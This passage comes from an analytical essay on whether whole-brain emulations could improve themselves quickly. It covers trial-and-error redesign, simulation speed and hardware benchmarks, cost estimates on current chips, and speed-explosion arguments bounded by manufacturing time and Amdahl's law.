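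Chalmers suggests that brute-force emulation might work without much understanding of the brain, and that the understanding could follow once people can experiment easily on the emulation. They could record every simulated neuron at every step, silence a single cell, and rerun the same second of thought from the same saved state to see what changed, which neuroscientists can't do with a living brain.

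AI research gives some idea of how far this access would take emulation researchers. Engineers can already record every number inside a neural network, change any of them and run the network again. They have learned a good deal this way, but not enough to write better weights by hand. They also designed the network's learning rule, whereas emulation researchers would still have to work out the brain's learning rules. Complete access would put emulation researchers well ahead of today's neuroscientists, but it might take them many years to use it to develop a theory of how a person thinks.

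How many years an emulated mind would need to redesign itself depends partly on what intelligence is like. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) contrasts the possibility that general intelligence has a compact theory, as gravity does, with the possibility that it is a large collection of special tricks. If there is a compact theory, experiments on emulations might uncover a few principles that improve everything at once, though the people who found them might prefer to write a new AI rather than modify an emulated brain. If intelligence is a collection of tricks, each improvement would be a separate project.

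### Searching without understanding

Developers might be able to improve an emulation by trial and error, even if they don't fully understand how it works. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how they could alter the software to mimic the effect of a drug, an operation or a genetic change, then test the altered copies, keep those that do better and delete the rest. Shulman expects most alterations to leave an emulation "cognitively impaired or mentally ill", while a few make it more productive. Sotala suggests that a project could try this on thousands or even millions of copies. Unlike a brain surgeon, the developers could go back to the original after a failed change, and would lose only computing time.

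Copying also allows unusually well-controlled experiments, because the altered and unaltered subjects start out identical. Small improvements would still be hard to detect. Suppose an emulation's score on a day of research tasks varies by about 10% from one run to the next, and a change raises the average by 1%. By the usual statistical standards, a project would need roughly 1,600 runs with the change and 1,600 without it for a good chance of detecting the improvement. A million runs would be enough to test about 600 changes if all of them were compared with the same unaltered runs. If one change in a hundred works, the first round would pick out about five real improvements and about 15 useless changes that happened to score well, and the project would have to retest all of them.

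Combining the improvements is another problem. Twenty changes can be combined in over a million ways, and if the parts of a brain depend on one another, developers can't assume that the gains will add up. It may even be impossible to derive the behaviour of a whole mind from the behaviour of its parts. Sotala thinks that this would slow self-improvement but that a systematic search through related designs could still make progress.

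Brains are probably less fragile than the third step of the argument implies. People differ in their genes and in the fine wiring of their brains, yet most are sane and can learn, so brains evidently tolerate a good deal of small variation. No one knows how well they would tolerate changes outside the range already found in people, and large gains in intelligence would require such changes.

The fourth step, about testing, is harder to answer. Yudkowsky worried that emulations of smart people who had seemed nice at first might end up "all slowly going insane in the same way". Copies of one person share that person's weaknesses, so a change that causes a breakdown in one copy after ten subjective years might do the same in all of them. Developers can test a million changes in parallel, but each test must still run for ten subjective years to reveal such a breakdown.

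Shulman points out that if some changes to an emulated mind raise productivity but also increase the risk of insanity or alter the mind's values, competition could force everyone to adopt them. Redesign would then go faster than a careful project would allow, and some of the harm would appear only after the changes had spread.

Motives need testing too. Sotala gives the example of an emulation that is distressed by the deaths of its friends and edits itself to believe they are still alive. It would feel better, and it might no longer want to reverse the edit. Backups only protect against this if somebody other than the edited mind decides when to restore them.

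The number of changes developers could test also depends on what they are willing to do to their subjects. Yudkowsky called the process completely unethical and spoke of torture and murder. Hanson replied that it did not seem obviously unethical to try shortcuts on a willing volunteer, or on oneself. Developers who asked for consent and refused to delete failed copies would need hardware to keep every damaged copy running, and could test far fewer changes.

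### Changes that developers could try

Removing fatigue is the change with the best evidence behind it. Shulman proposes saving an emulation at its most productive and starting a fresh copy from that state for every short task. He thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. His evidence comes from research on people, including studies of medical errors during very long shifts and of short rest breaks among computer workers.

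Replacing a tired emulation with a rested copy requires only saving and loading files, not redesigning the mind. But the copy lacks anything the tired emulation learned after the state was saved, which is a problem for research. Shulman suggests saving a new state once the emulation has studied the material for a longer project. Sotala mentions that developers could instead edit out the neural effects of boredom and tiredness, but they would have to know which effects those are and whether the brain needs them for anything else.

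Developers could also alter the emulated brain's chemistry. Drugs already change people's alertness and mood, but developers could make changes that no drug can, such as raising the level of one signalling chemical in one small region. This would work only if the emulation's equations included that chemistry, and a model simplified to save computing might leave it out. There is little evidence that such changes would make anyone much more intelligent. Existing drugs can keep a tired scientist working, but no known drug gives an ordinary scientist exceptional ability.

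Shulman expects more from education. A project could put thousands of copies of one person through different courses, test them all, and use the best as the starting point for the next round. Some of the resulting methods might suit only that person, but others could help emulations of other people. Teaching certainly makes people more capable, and controlled experiments on identical students would be far more informative than anything schools can do now.

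Education doesn't change the brain's architecture, though, which may limit how far the process can go. Chalmers reports a teacher's parody of Good's argument, in which people train a superteacher, who trains an even better one, until there is a "teaching explosion". He doubts this would work, because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the brain's limited capacity may bring diminishing returns.

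A more drastic change would be to add neurons. Sotala suggests that extra parallel processing might let a mind follow more trains of thought at once and consider more in each decision. He cites studies that found a correlation between brain size and intelligence among rats, among humans, and across species. But the brains in these studies had grown to their size from the start, so the studies don't show that an adult brain would benefit from a billion extra neurons, or how to wire them in. The brain can reorganise itself to some extent. Blind people who read Braille, for example, come to use more of the cortex for their reading fingers. An emulation that can learn might likewise come to use the new neurons over months or years, but nobody has evidence that it would reason better as a result.

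More working memory would be especially useful to a researcher, since people have so little of it. But Loosemore suggests that it may be hard to add. If working memory depends on connecting every item to every other item, the number of connections grows much faster than the number of items. Four items need six connections, eight need 28, and a hundred need 4,950. It is unknown whether the brain's working memory is built this way, so developers can't yet tell whether doubling it would take a small change or a complete reconstruction.

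The most ambitious idea is to add a new mental module, a part of the mind that specialises in one kind of information. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's proposal for a "codic cortex", which would perceive computer code much as the visual cortex perceives objects. Just as people see a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light, a programmer with a codic cortex might see directly that two differently written programs do the same thing. Nobody has designed a module for a brain and connected it, and the supporting evidence is general. Algorithms written for one type of problem often do far better than general-purpose ones, and psychologists have proposed that humans have modules for language, faces and number, among others.

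Sotala adds that a module for designing modules would have a disproportionate effect, since it would improve the mind's ability to improve itself further. Of the candidates, it would do the most to start recursive self-improvement, but developers could hardly build it without understanding that they lack. They could have rested copies almost at once, but these would do much less. Shulman compares that gain to a single multiplication of output, and it couldn't be repeated once the mind was always fully rested.

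### Why AI has the easier start

AI's advantage over an emulation can't come simply from being software, because an emulation is software too. The programs people write today are easier to edit than brains, but perhaps only because those programs are simple. Programmers use languages in which one readable line stands for many machine operations, and these languages work because people can understand what the program is meant to do at each stage. Nobody has a comparable language for the inside of a trained neural network, and an AGI as complex as a person might find its own weights as hard to revise as a neuroscientist would find a brain.

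An AGI does have other advantages. Its developers know its training procedure and objective because they chose them, even if they can't follow what the trained system is doing. Sotala notes that they might even design the AGI to be easy to understand and let it read its own design documents. They can also copy it to run many experiments at once and get results quickly. Emulations can be copied just as easily and may also give quick results if they run fast enough, but they have no training procedure for developers to revise.

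An AI developer can change a learning rule, train again and compare the results without knowing how the change will affect individual weights. A brain's nearest equivalent to a training procedure is the genome that guides its growth, together with its upbringing. To change that procedure and run it again, developers would have to grow a new brain in simulation and raise the simulated child.

In real time this takes about 18 years, which is too slow to improve anything quickly. A simulated childhood would take 3.6 years at 5 times human speed and 6.6 days at 1,000 times. The table gives the same calculation for longer and shorter tests, leaving aside whether such speeds are achievable.

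| What the emulation lives through | At human speed | At 5 times | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short test of one change | 1 year | 10 weeks | 3.7 days | 9 hours |
| A long test for sanity and learning | 10 years | 2 years | 5 weeks | 3.7 days |
| A childhood | 18 years | 3.6 years | 9 weeks | 6.6 days |
| A childhood and ten years of research training | 28 years | 5.6 years | 15 weeks | 10 days |

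At 72 times human speed, a childhood would take three months, about as long as a large AI training run can take now, so the length of childhood would not by itself make this method slower than AI training. Chalmers allows that genetic engineering might make reproduction extendible, and a simulated childhood with an edited genome would be a faster version of that method.

However, the calculation omits the hardest part, which is simulating how a brain develops. A scan of an adult brain records how the brain is wired but not how it grew. To see what an altered gene would do, developers would have to simulate cells dividing, moving into place and connecting, and they can't get that model from an adult scan. They could avoid part of the problem by scanning a newborn's brain and varying its upbringing or the rules by which its synapses change, but they still couldn't test genetic changes that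 act before birth.

The child would also need company. At 1,000 times human speed, waiting for a biological parent's ten-second answer would take nearly three hours for the child, so the parents, teachers and friends would have to be emulations running at the same speed. Most of these experiments on children would presumably fail, and the children, unlike Hanson's willing volunteer, could not agree to the risk.

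Small-scale tests would also be less useful for emulations than for AI. The nearest equivalent of a small AI model would be an emulated fly or mouse. Tests on an emulated mouse might show whether a new synapse rule improves memory, but not whether it helps people do mathematics. Testing the abilities that matter most to research would require a whole human mind every time.

### Impossible, or slow at first

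None of these difficulties makes redesign impossible. It would be impossible if the human brain were already as good as any mind of its type could be, or if no feasible search could find the improvements. Chalmers finds the first possibility, that there is no easy path from minds like ours to more intelligent ones, not very plausible. Human variation gives him some support, since people with the same basic architecture differ widely in ability, so fairly small differences between brains must matter a great deal. But this shows only that a brain can be as good as the best ones alive, and an emulation project would probably start with one of those.

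Backups and copies make it easy to imagine that the search would be feasible, even if wasteful. The claim that redesign would be slow at first is much better supported. The changes available immediately are mostly one-off gains, and those that could lead to further changes require either a theory of how the brain thinks or many long experiments. Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about most of what emulations would do, but he too expected that learning to modify human nature substantially would take some time.

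Whether redesign would later speed up depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in its ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first successful redesign makes an emulation 10% more intelligent, however that is measured. If each later round also adds 10%, the emulation would be nearly seven times as intelligent after 20 rounds. If each gain is only half the one before, as in Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. The thesis could hold for some designs and fail for others. Chalmers suspects that enhanced biological brains would be at best a first stage in an explosion, partly because the brain's architecture may limit them. A faithful emulation would have the same architecture.

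Even if the gains kept coming, the process might not be fast. If each round needs a ten-year test to check that the new mind stays sane and keeps learning, 20 rounds take 200 subjective years. That would take 40 calendar years at 5 times human speed, or 73 days at 1,000 times. Only the faster case would be a hard takeoff, and it would need enough hardware to run all the test subjects at that speed.

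## How much faster than a brain an emulation could run

Twenty rounds of redesign could take 40 years or 73 days, depending on how fast an emulation can run, and estimates of that speed vary widely. Participants in the 2008 debate assumed emulations would run between a thousand and a million times faster than a brain. By one estimate, the practical limit on 2026 chips is about 5 times faster. The Fudan simulation ran far below real time, meaning it took much longer than a second to simulate a second of brain activity.

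### The case for a millionfold speed-up

People who expect very fast emulations sometimes also expect large numbers of them. In *Researcher returns diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports the claim that cheap emulation would let a million top researchers work at a million times human speed. He disputes what others conclude from this about research, but he takes the speed seriously and argues for it in *Scales*, a chapter of his book *The Age of Em*.

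Hanson compares the speed of signals in brains and electronics. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, whereas signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light. If signal delays set the limit, an emulation in a brain-sized machine could run between one million and 300 million times as fast as the brain.

The other comparison is based on how long a neuron takes to fire. A real neuron usually needs at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits can switch in about 1.5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Hanson supposes that a program could compute one firing in 10,000 switching cycles, or 15 nanoseconds, which would make it about 1.3 million times as fast as the neuron. He adds that energy and cooling must be cheap enough to make the fastest circuits worth using.

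The physics is sound, but nobody has built a brain-sized computer from circuits like these. An ordinary processor runs at about 3 billion cycles a second, over 200 times slower than Hanson's circuits. At that rate, an emulation that needed his 10,000 cycles for a 20-millisecond human reaction would run 6,000 times faster than a brain. The figure of 10,000 cycles is also a guess. Brain simulations usually advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so the reaction takes 200 steps, which leaves only 50 cycles for each. Fetching a single item from a separate memory chip often takes longer than that.

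The possible speedup also depends on the machine's size. Signals in a machine 50 metres across have over 300 times as far to go as in a brain, which is about 15 centimetres long. This lowers the maximum speedup for the fastest nerve fibres from about a million times to under 4,000. That would still be fast enough for a hard takeoff, so distance alone doesn't rule one out.

### What the computer does in each step

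In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) divide each round of a brain simulation into four stages:

1. Each processor updates its own neurons and notes which of them fire.
2. It packs the list of firing neurons into a message.
3. The processors exchange their messages.
4. Each processor looks up the synapses of the neurons that fired and passes the signal on to the receiving neurons, after the delay that belongs to each connection.

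If the emulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the computer must complete 10,000 steps a second to keep up with real time. At 100 times human speed, it has one microsecond for each step. At a million times, it has a tenth of a nanosecond, in which light travels three centimetres.

The more biological detail a model includes, the more arithmetic each step takes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates for running a human brain in real time range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second. The low figure is for a very simple model, and the high one applies if molecular detail matters. A computer that could run the simplest model at a million times human speed would be a billion times too slow to run the most detailed one in real time.

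In practice, moving data often limits a simulation's speed more than arithmetic does. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Digital Twin Brain*, from the Fudan group's human-scale simulations, that memory access and communication were the main limits. A simple neuron needs only a few operations per step, but its synapses are scattered across the computer's memory, and the processor has to wait while it fetches them. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and processor, has lagged behind computing power.

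Communication is slow because the messages are small. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. On average, each process sends its spikes to about 19,000 others, in messages of 357 bytes. The network approaches its full capacity only with messages of several thousand bytes, and a single hop takes 1.07 microseconds however small the message is.

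Feng and colleagues deal with this partly by bundling messages going the same way. They also use the brain's signal delays. A spike takes about 76 steps on average to reach its target, so the computer can send most messages in the background while it works on later steps. But the shortest delays last only one step, which leaves no spare time for those messages.

Energy also limits how fast an emulation could run. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 nanojoules per synaptic event, meaning one spike arriving at one synapse. A human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses. If its neurons fired once a second on average, a real-time simulation at that efficiency would draw 2.2 megawatts, about 100,000 times what a brain uses. At 1,000 times human speed it would draw 2.2 gigawatts, as much as two large nuclear reactors produce, and at a million times it would need more than half of the world's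 electricity.

These figures come from a small network of very simple neurons, and a whole brain, which has longer connections, would probably use more energy per event. But efficiency has improved quickly. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) cites earlier measurements of almost 6 microjoules per event, over 400 times as much. Another 400-fold improvement would reduce the power needed for an emulation at 1,000 times human speed to about 6 megawatts, but an emulation at a million times human speed would still need several gigawatts.

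### More copies or more speed

An owner who doubles her hardware can run twice as many emulations, because the copies don't need to exchange spikes with one another. To speed up a single emulation, she has to divide its brain among more chips. Each chip then updates fewer neurons, but the chips still have to exchange messages in every step.

Suppose each step takes 10 microseconds of computing and 5 microseconds of communication. Adding chips shortens the computing time but not the communication time.

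| Chips | Time per step | Speed of one emulation | Total speed if the chips run separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 15 µs | 6.7 times real time | 6.7 times |
| 10 times as many | 6 µs | 16.7 times | 67 times |
| 100 times as many | 5.1 µs | 19.6 times | 667 times |

This emulation would never reach 20 times real time, however many chips it used. The example is generous, because communication usually takes longer as the number of chips grows. Schöfmann and colleagues ran their test network at 22.7 times real time on four chips, but at no more than 15.6 times on eight. Two separate simulations, each on four chips, would together have covered about 45 seconds of brain time each second.

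Improving hardware design can help more than adding hardware. *NeuroRing* (2026) compares two clusters of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, running the same test network. The earlier cluster used 432 FPGAs and ran at 4 times real time. The later one used 35, ran at 20 times real time, and needed about a sixteenth of the energy per synaptic event. A router built to carry spikes accounted for much of the improvement. Simula, Pastorelli and colleagues (2018) also found in *Real-time cortical simulations* that fast connections between processors matter for both speed and energy use.

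Adding chips helps while each one still has a lot of work to do. Feng and colleagues report that spreading the same whole-brain model over more nodes gave them 94% of the ideal gain in speed. Each node held millions of neurons, so there was still plenty of computing to divide.

Hanson allows for such a limit, which he calls the "top cheap speed". It is the highest speed at which the cost of running an emulation is still nearly proportional to its speed. In a summary of *The Age of Em*, he suggests that this holds up to at least a million times human speed. The test network reached its limit on existing hardware at around 20 times.

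### Measured speeds

Researchers mostly compare simulators on one test network, the cortical microcircuit. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of the cortex's surface and has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, with wiring statistics from rats and cats. According to *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021), it is the smallest network with both a realistic number of synapses per neuron and a realistic chance that two neurons connect.

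The microcircuit speeds below come from a comparison by Schöfmann and colleagues, and most of the speeds for larger models from a survey by Lu and colleagues. The figure for a square centimetre of cortex is from *Scaling of a large-scale simulation of synchronous slow-wave and asynchronous awake-like activity* (2019). All the models except the analogue chip use simple neurons in software or digital circuits.

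| System | Size | Detail | Speed against real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2, one analogue chip | 512 neurons, 131,072 synapses | Electronic circuits that imitate neurons | About 1,000 times faster, by design |
| Microcircuit, 4 Graphcore chips (2026) | 77,000 neurons, 300 million synapses | Simple neurons, fixed synapses | 22.7 times faster |
| Microcircuit, 35 FPGAs (2023) | Same | Same | 20 times faster |
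| Microcircuit, one graphics processor (2023) | Same | Same | 3.7 times faster |
| Microcircuit, conventional processors (2022) | Same | Same | 1.9 times faster |
| Microcircuit, SpiNNaker brain-inspired computer (2019) | Same | Same | Equal |
| Eon Systems' fruit fly (2026) | 127,400 neurons, 50 million synapses | Simple neurons, virtual body | Equal, unconfirmed |
| Square centimetre of cortex, 1,024 processor cores (2019) | 27 billion synapses | Simple neurons | About 30 times slower |
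| Cat-scale cerebellum (2019) | 1 billion neurons | Simple neurons, 1 ms steps | 1.3 times faster |
| Large cortex model, K computer | 6 billion neurons, 24.5 trillion synapses | Simple neurons, wiring based on distance | 322 times slower |
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion neurons | Simple neurons, 0.1 ms steps | 416 times slower |
| Human-scale brain, 14,012 graphics processors (2023) | 86 billion neurons, 47.8 trillion synapses | Simple neurons, wiring extrapolated from scans | 65 to 119 times slower |

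The claim about the fly comes from a personal website, *The Promise and the Paradox* (2026), and is much weaker evidence than the published benchmarks. The human-scale model ran more slowly when the simulated brain was more active. Simulating one second of brain time took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and almost 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second.

The microcircuit results are more solid, because researchers check that a fast simulation still behaves like a slower, trusted one. The team behind the 35-FPGA machine, for example, recorded every spike and compared the statistics, according to *Constructive community race* (2025). The record speed rose from real time in 2019 to 20 times real time in 2023, but only to 22.7 times by 2026. Schöfmann and colleagues write that brain modellers would like a 100-fold speed-up. They want it for studies of learning,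 which may have to cover hours or days of brain activity.

### Why a small model's speed doesn't carry over

A human brain has over half a million times as many synapses as the microcircuit. If the brain consisted of separate patches of cortex, each patch could run on its own four Graphcore chips at 22.7 times real time, for a total of about 2.3 million chips. But the patches are connected, so at every simulation step the chips would have to exchange spikes across a network the size of a large building.

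The fastest microcircuit simulations avoid most of this by fitting into a few chips. Graphcore's chips have memory beside each processing core, which is much quicker to reach than separate memory chips. This memory is small, so the microcircuit needed at least four chips. Lindqvist and Podobas (2024), in *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, fitted the whole network onto a single FPGA and ran it 25% faster than real time. They also found that on-chip memory was the limit.

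BrainScaleS-2 can run so fast because its electronic circuits behave like neurons instead of calculating what neurons would do. But each neuron circuit accepts only 256 synapses, compared with thousands for a neuron in the cortex. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the microcircuit alone would need over 2,000 of these chips. A human brain would need over a billion, and signals between them would have to travel a thousand times faster than in the brain to keep up.

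Size doesn't always make a simulation slow. The billion-neuron cerebellum model ran slightly faster than real time, though it had over 10,000 times as many neurons as the microcircuit. The cerebellum's regular, repeating structure makes it easier to divide among processors, and the model used time steps of 1 millisecond, ten times the usual length. Feng and colleagues also kept 91% of the efficiency when they enlarged the brain model and the computer together. In principle, a bigger brain mainly needs a bigger computer, as long as the simulation runs slowly enough for messages to arrive in time.

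Brains are also unevenly connected, which makes it hard to divide the work of simulating one equally among processors. In the Fudan model, some small regions had 35 times as many outgoing connections as others. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) notes that all the processors have to stay in step, so the one with the most work limits the speed of the whole simulation.

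Most of the fast models also leave out features an emulation would need, because their neurons are single points without branches and their synapses don't learn. More detailed models are usually much smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues describe BAAIWorm, a worm model with 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long and with up to 14 types of ion channel. Its simulated body moves in real time, but that is little evidence of how fast 86 billion neurons could run.

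### What one emulation might cost on present-day chips

The most explicit estimate for a full-sized emulation is in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an April 2026 memo by a contributor to the forum LessWrong who posts as djbinder. The estimate is in H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, each with 80 gigabytes of fast memory. According to djbinder, one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at up to about 5 times real time. The detailed calculation is in an appendix that Claude mostly wrote, as djbinder acknowledges. It goes like this:

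1. Start from a detailed model in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, which divides every neuron into five compartments. Running it in real time takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. One H100 can do about 6.7 × 10^13 operations of this kind, so the arithmetic alone would need about 209,000 chips.
2. Add long-term learning, which the model leaves out. This roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the memory, and brings the memory to about 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes).
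3. Update each synapse only when a spike reaches it. At one spike a second, a synapse then needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. The neurons still need updating in every step, and the chips handle scattered updates badly, so the saving for the whole simulation is only 10- to 50-fold.
4. Store many of the numbers at half the usual precision. This halves the arithmetic and reduces the memory to about 3.5 petabytes.
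5. Count the chips. The arithmetic now needs about 5,000, but it takes about 40,000 to hold 3.5 petabytes. Deleting the weakest synapses might reduce the memory to 2 petabytes or even 1, and the number of chips to about 20,000 or 10,000.
6. Multiply by a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

The fifth step in the appendix seems to count the saving from lower precision twice. A closer estimate for the arithmetic would be about 9,000 chips. This doesn't affect the cost, because memory determines how many chips the emulation needs.

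djbinder estimates the speed for the middle case of 20,000 chips. Each chip then holds 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. Running at 10 times real time is too fast, because each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds. At 5 times real time, each step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for synapses and communication.

The limit of 5 therefore applies to the cheapest machine that can hold the brain. Someone willing to pay for ten times as many chips could cut the updating time to about one microsecond, and communication would become the main limit. According to djbinder, no number of chips could go beyond 100 times real time, because a single exchange across the network takes about a microsecond, which would leave no time for computing. This seems too strict, because many spikes take dozens of steps to arrive, a delay that Feng and colleagues'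 method exploits. Messages between distant regions could therefore travel while the chips carry on computing. Engineers would still have to keep neurons with very short delays between them on the same chip or on nearby chips.

The speed estimate depends most on how much biological detail the emulation includes. Simulating a neuron without compartments takes roughly a hundredth of the computing, which would reduce the 11 microseconds to about 0.1. If emulations need more of the brain's chemistry, these chips might not be able to run them even in real time. The cost estimate depends mainly on how much information each synapse needs and how many synapses an emulation can do without. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works after losing half or more of its synapses. Nor has anyone published benchmarks for delivering spikes in this way across tens of thousands of chips, which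 the appendix treats as a major unknown.

At these prices, an hour of the emulation's subjective time costs $8,000 at 5 times real time and $40,000 at human speed in the middle case, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's work. Running the emulation more slowly would save little once memory is the main cost. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains Hanson's reasoning that a slower emulation needs less computing power but just as much memory. On djbinder's figures, memory is already the main cost at human speed, unless the emulation's owner can move it to cheaper and slower memory.

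These are prices for today's chips, and the first human emulations are probably decades away. If hardware costs halved every three years for 21 years, $40,000 an hour would fall to about $300. Speed might improve less, since it depends on how quickly chips exchange messages as well as on how much computing a dollar buys. Chips designed for emulation could do better on both, as the FPGA clusters suggest, but nobody has designed one for a whole human brain.

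### How AI systems compare

AI systems already do many tasks much faster than people. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens (word fragments), which a language model producing 60 tokens a second would finish in 50 seconds. This would cost a few cents, by djbinder's estimate. An emulation running at human speed would need several hours to write the same memo, at $40,000 an hour.

The model is faster because it needs far fewer steps to write the memo, not because it takes steps faster. An emulation has to reproduce all the brain activity of a person writing for several hours, including activity unrelated to the memo. If the model has 100 layers and works through all of them for each token, it completes 6,000 layers a second, somewhat fewer than the 10,000 steps a second in a real-time emulation.

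Language models also suit existing chips better than emulations do. They mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and an H100 has special circuits for this that are about 15 times as fast as the ones a brain simulation can use. One copy of a model's weights in memory can also serve many users at once. Emulations that learn can't share memory this way, because their synapses soon diverge.

AI systems face physical limits too. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argued that 2024 manufacturing methods could build hardware that ran an AI up to about a million times faster, though it wouldn't be cheap. The reply was that larger chips might have to run at lower clock speeds because signals take time to cross them. Hanson's argument about emulations faces the same difficulty.

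If an AI model is too slow, its developers can train a smaller one that is faster and perhaps slightly less capable, or use a large model for hard problems and a small one for the rest. Developers of an emulation have to start with a whole human brain and find out what they can safely leave out.

They could also try distillation, which means training an ordinary neural network to imitate the emulation. Djbinder guesses that this would work for predicting a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but is much less confident that it could capture how someone's thoughts and memories develop over months or years. A distilled copy would also be a simulation rather than an emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues use those terms.

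## What thinking faster would add to research

A researcher who thinks five times as fast as her colleagues will finish her work sooner, but not in a fifth of the time if she spends part of the year waiting for results. In some early arguments about machine minds, the gain is much more than fivefold because the fast thinkers design the computers they run on.

### The speed explosion

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published an early version of this argument in 1985. He assumed that computing progressed at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists, and that machines would one day join them. According to *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, an online summary of his article, growth in his model reaches infinity 11 years after there are as many machine scientists as human ones in the field, which has 10,000.

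In 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, proposed a version that needs only speed. Chalmers quotes it, and so does the AI researcher Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?* Suppose that engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the engineers are themselves programs. The first doubling takes two years. The engineers then think twice as fast, so they fit the next two years of work into one, and the two years after that into six months. The times add up to a finite total:

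2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the engineers would be about a thousand times faster, with a day and a half of the four years left.

The total time depends on how fast the engineers are at the start. Emulations that started at 5 times human speed would finish the whole series in less than ten months. James Miller, another guest contributor to the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, guessed that the first emulation might need ten seconds to think as much as a person does in one. At that speed, the series would take 40 years, and ordinary engineers would do most of the work.

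The series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, which is more favourable than the growth rule with any finite *r*. Improvements to chips have been getting harder to find, so a team of fixed size would probably not achieve a doubling in two subjective years.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, put the argument in the form of an equation. Let *t* be calendar time and *y* the subjective time that the engineers have lived through. If computer speed grows exponentially with the time engineers spend on it, speed is e^y in suitable units. The engineers run on these computers, so speed is also the rate at which *y* grows:

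dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

The constant C depends on the starting point, and *y* goes to infinity as the date approaches C. Yudkowsky used the equation to compare engineers who use computers with engineers whose minds run on them. He guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, they might have finished the next generation of chips in 17 months instead of 18. In his model, engineers running on chips 64 times as fast would finish it in under nine days.

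He called the model "not the tiniest bit realistic" and did not offer it as a forecast. It gives the engineers robots and sensors that speed up along with them. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) had already described the 1996 series as an illustration of positive feedback and conceded that nothing justified an endless run of doublings. Others had doubted even the first few doublings. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Leitl (1996), replying on the mailing list where Yudkowsky posted the argument, pointed out that memory bandwidth was hardly rising.

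By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected much from faster hardware. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he noted that single-processor speed had hardly risen since 2004. He expected a self-improving AI to gain more from better algorithms and from spreading onto existing computers than from waiting for new chips.

### When each chip takes time to build

The engineers can't use a faster chip until a factory has made it. Suppose that 18 of the 24 months in the first round are spent thinking and the other six are spent on manufacturing and testing, which take the same amount of time however fast the engineers think.

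| Doubling | Thinking only | With six months of building |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 months | 24 months |
| Second | 12 months | 15 months |
| Third | 6 months | 10.5 months |
| Fourth | 3 months | 8.3 months |
| Tenth | 1.4 days | 6 months |
| First ten in all | 4 years | 8 years |
| First twenty in all | 4 years | 13 years |

Speed still doubles about every six months, much faster than the chip industry is used to, but it no longer reaches infinity on any date. The six-month minimum is also optimistic, since a new kind of chip often needs a new factory.

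By the tenth doubling, the engineers run at 512 times their original speed. They can solve a design problem that takes ten years of thought in about a week of calendar time, but six months of factory work lasts 256 years in their subjective time. They would have every reason to work on faster factories, and some of that work is also thinking, but they would have to build and test the new machinery at the speed of the existing machinery.

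### How much of research is thinking

The same reasoning applies to research in general. Let *p* be the share of their time that researchers at human speed spend thinking, and let *k* be the speed-up factor. A year's research then takes p/k years of thinking, plus 1 − p years of everything else. Research as a whole goes faster by this factor, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law:

1/((1 − p) + p/k)

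| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Gain at k = 5 | Gain at k = 1,000 | Gain at unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 5.0 | 500 | 1,000 |

If thinking takes up 90% of research time (*p* = 0.9), a year's research contains about 36 days of waiting. At 1,000 times human speed, the thinking would take eight hours but the waiting would still take 36 days, so raising the speed to a million times would save almost no more time. At 5 times human speed, which one estimate gives as the limit for 2026 chips, a decade of research would take between two and three years, and raising *p* further would help only a little.

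Mathematics has the highest *p*. Yudkowsky describes theoretical mathematics as a field limited only by the speed of human thought. Reading is similar. In the 2008 debate, Shulman imagined an emulation that studies for a hundred years in eight hours, which would take a speed-up of about 110,000. At 1,000 times human speed, the same studying would still take only five weeks. Programming also has a high *p*, but AI research as a whole has a lower one because researchers wait for training runs and compete for computing power.

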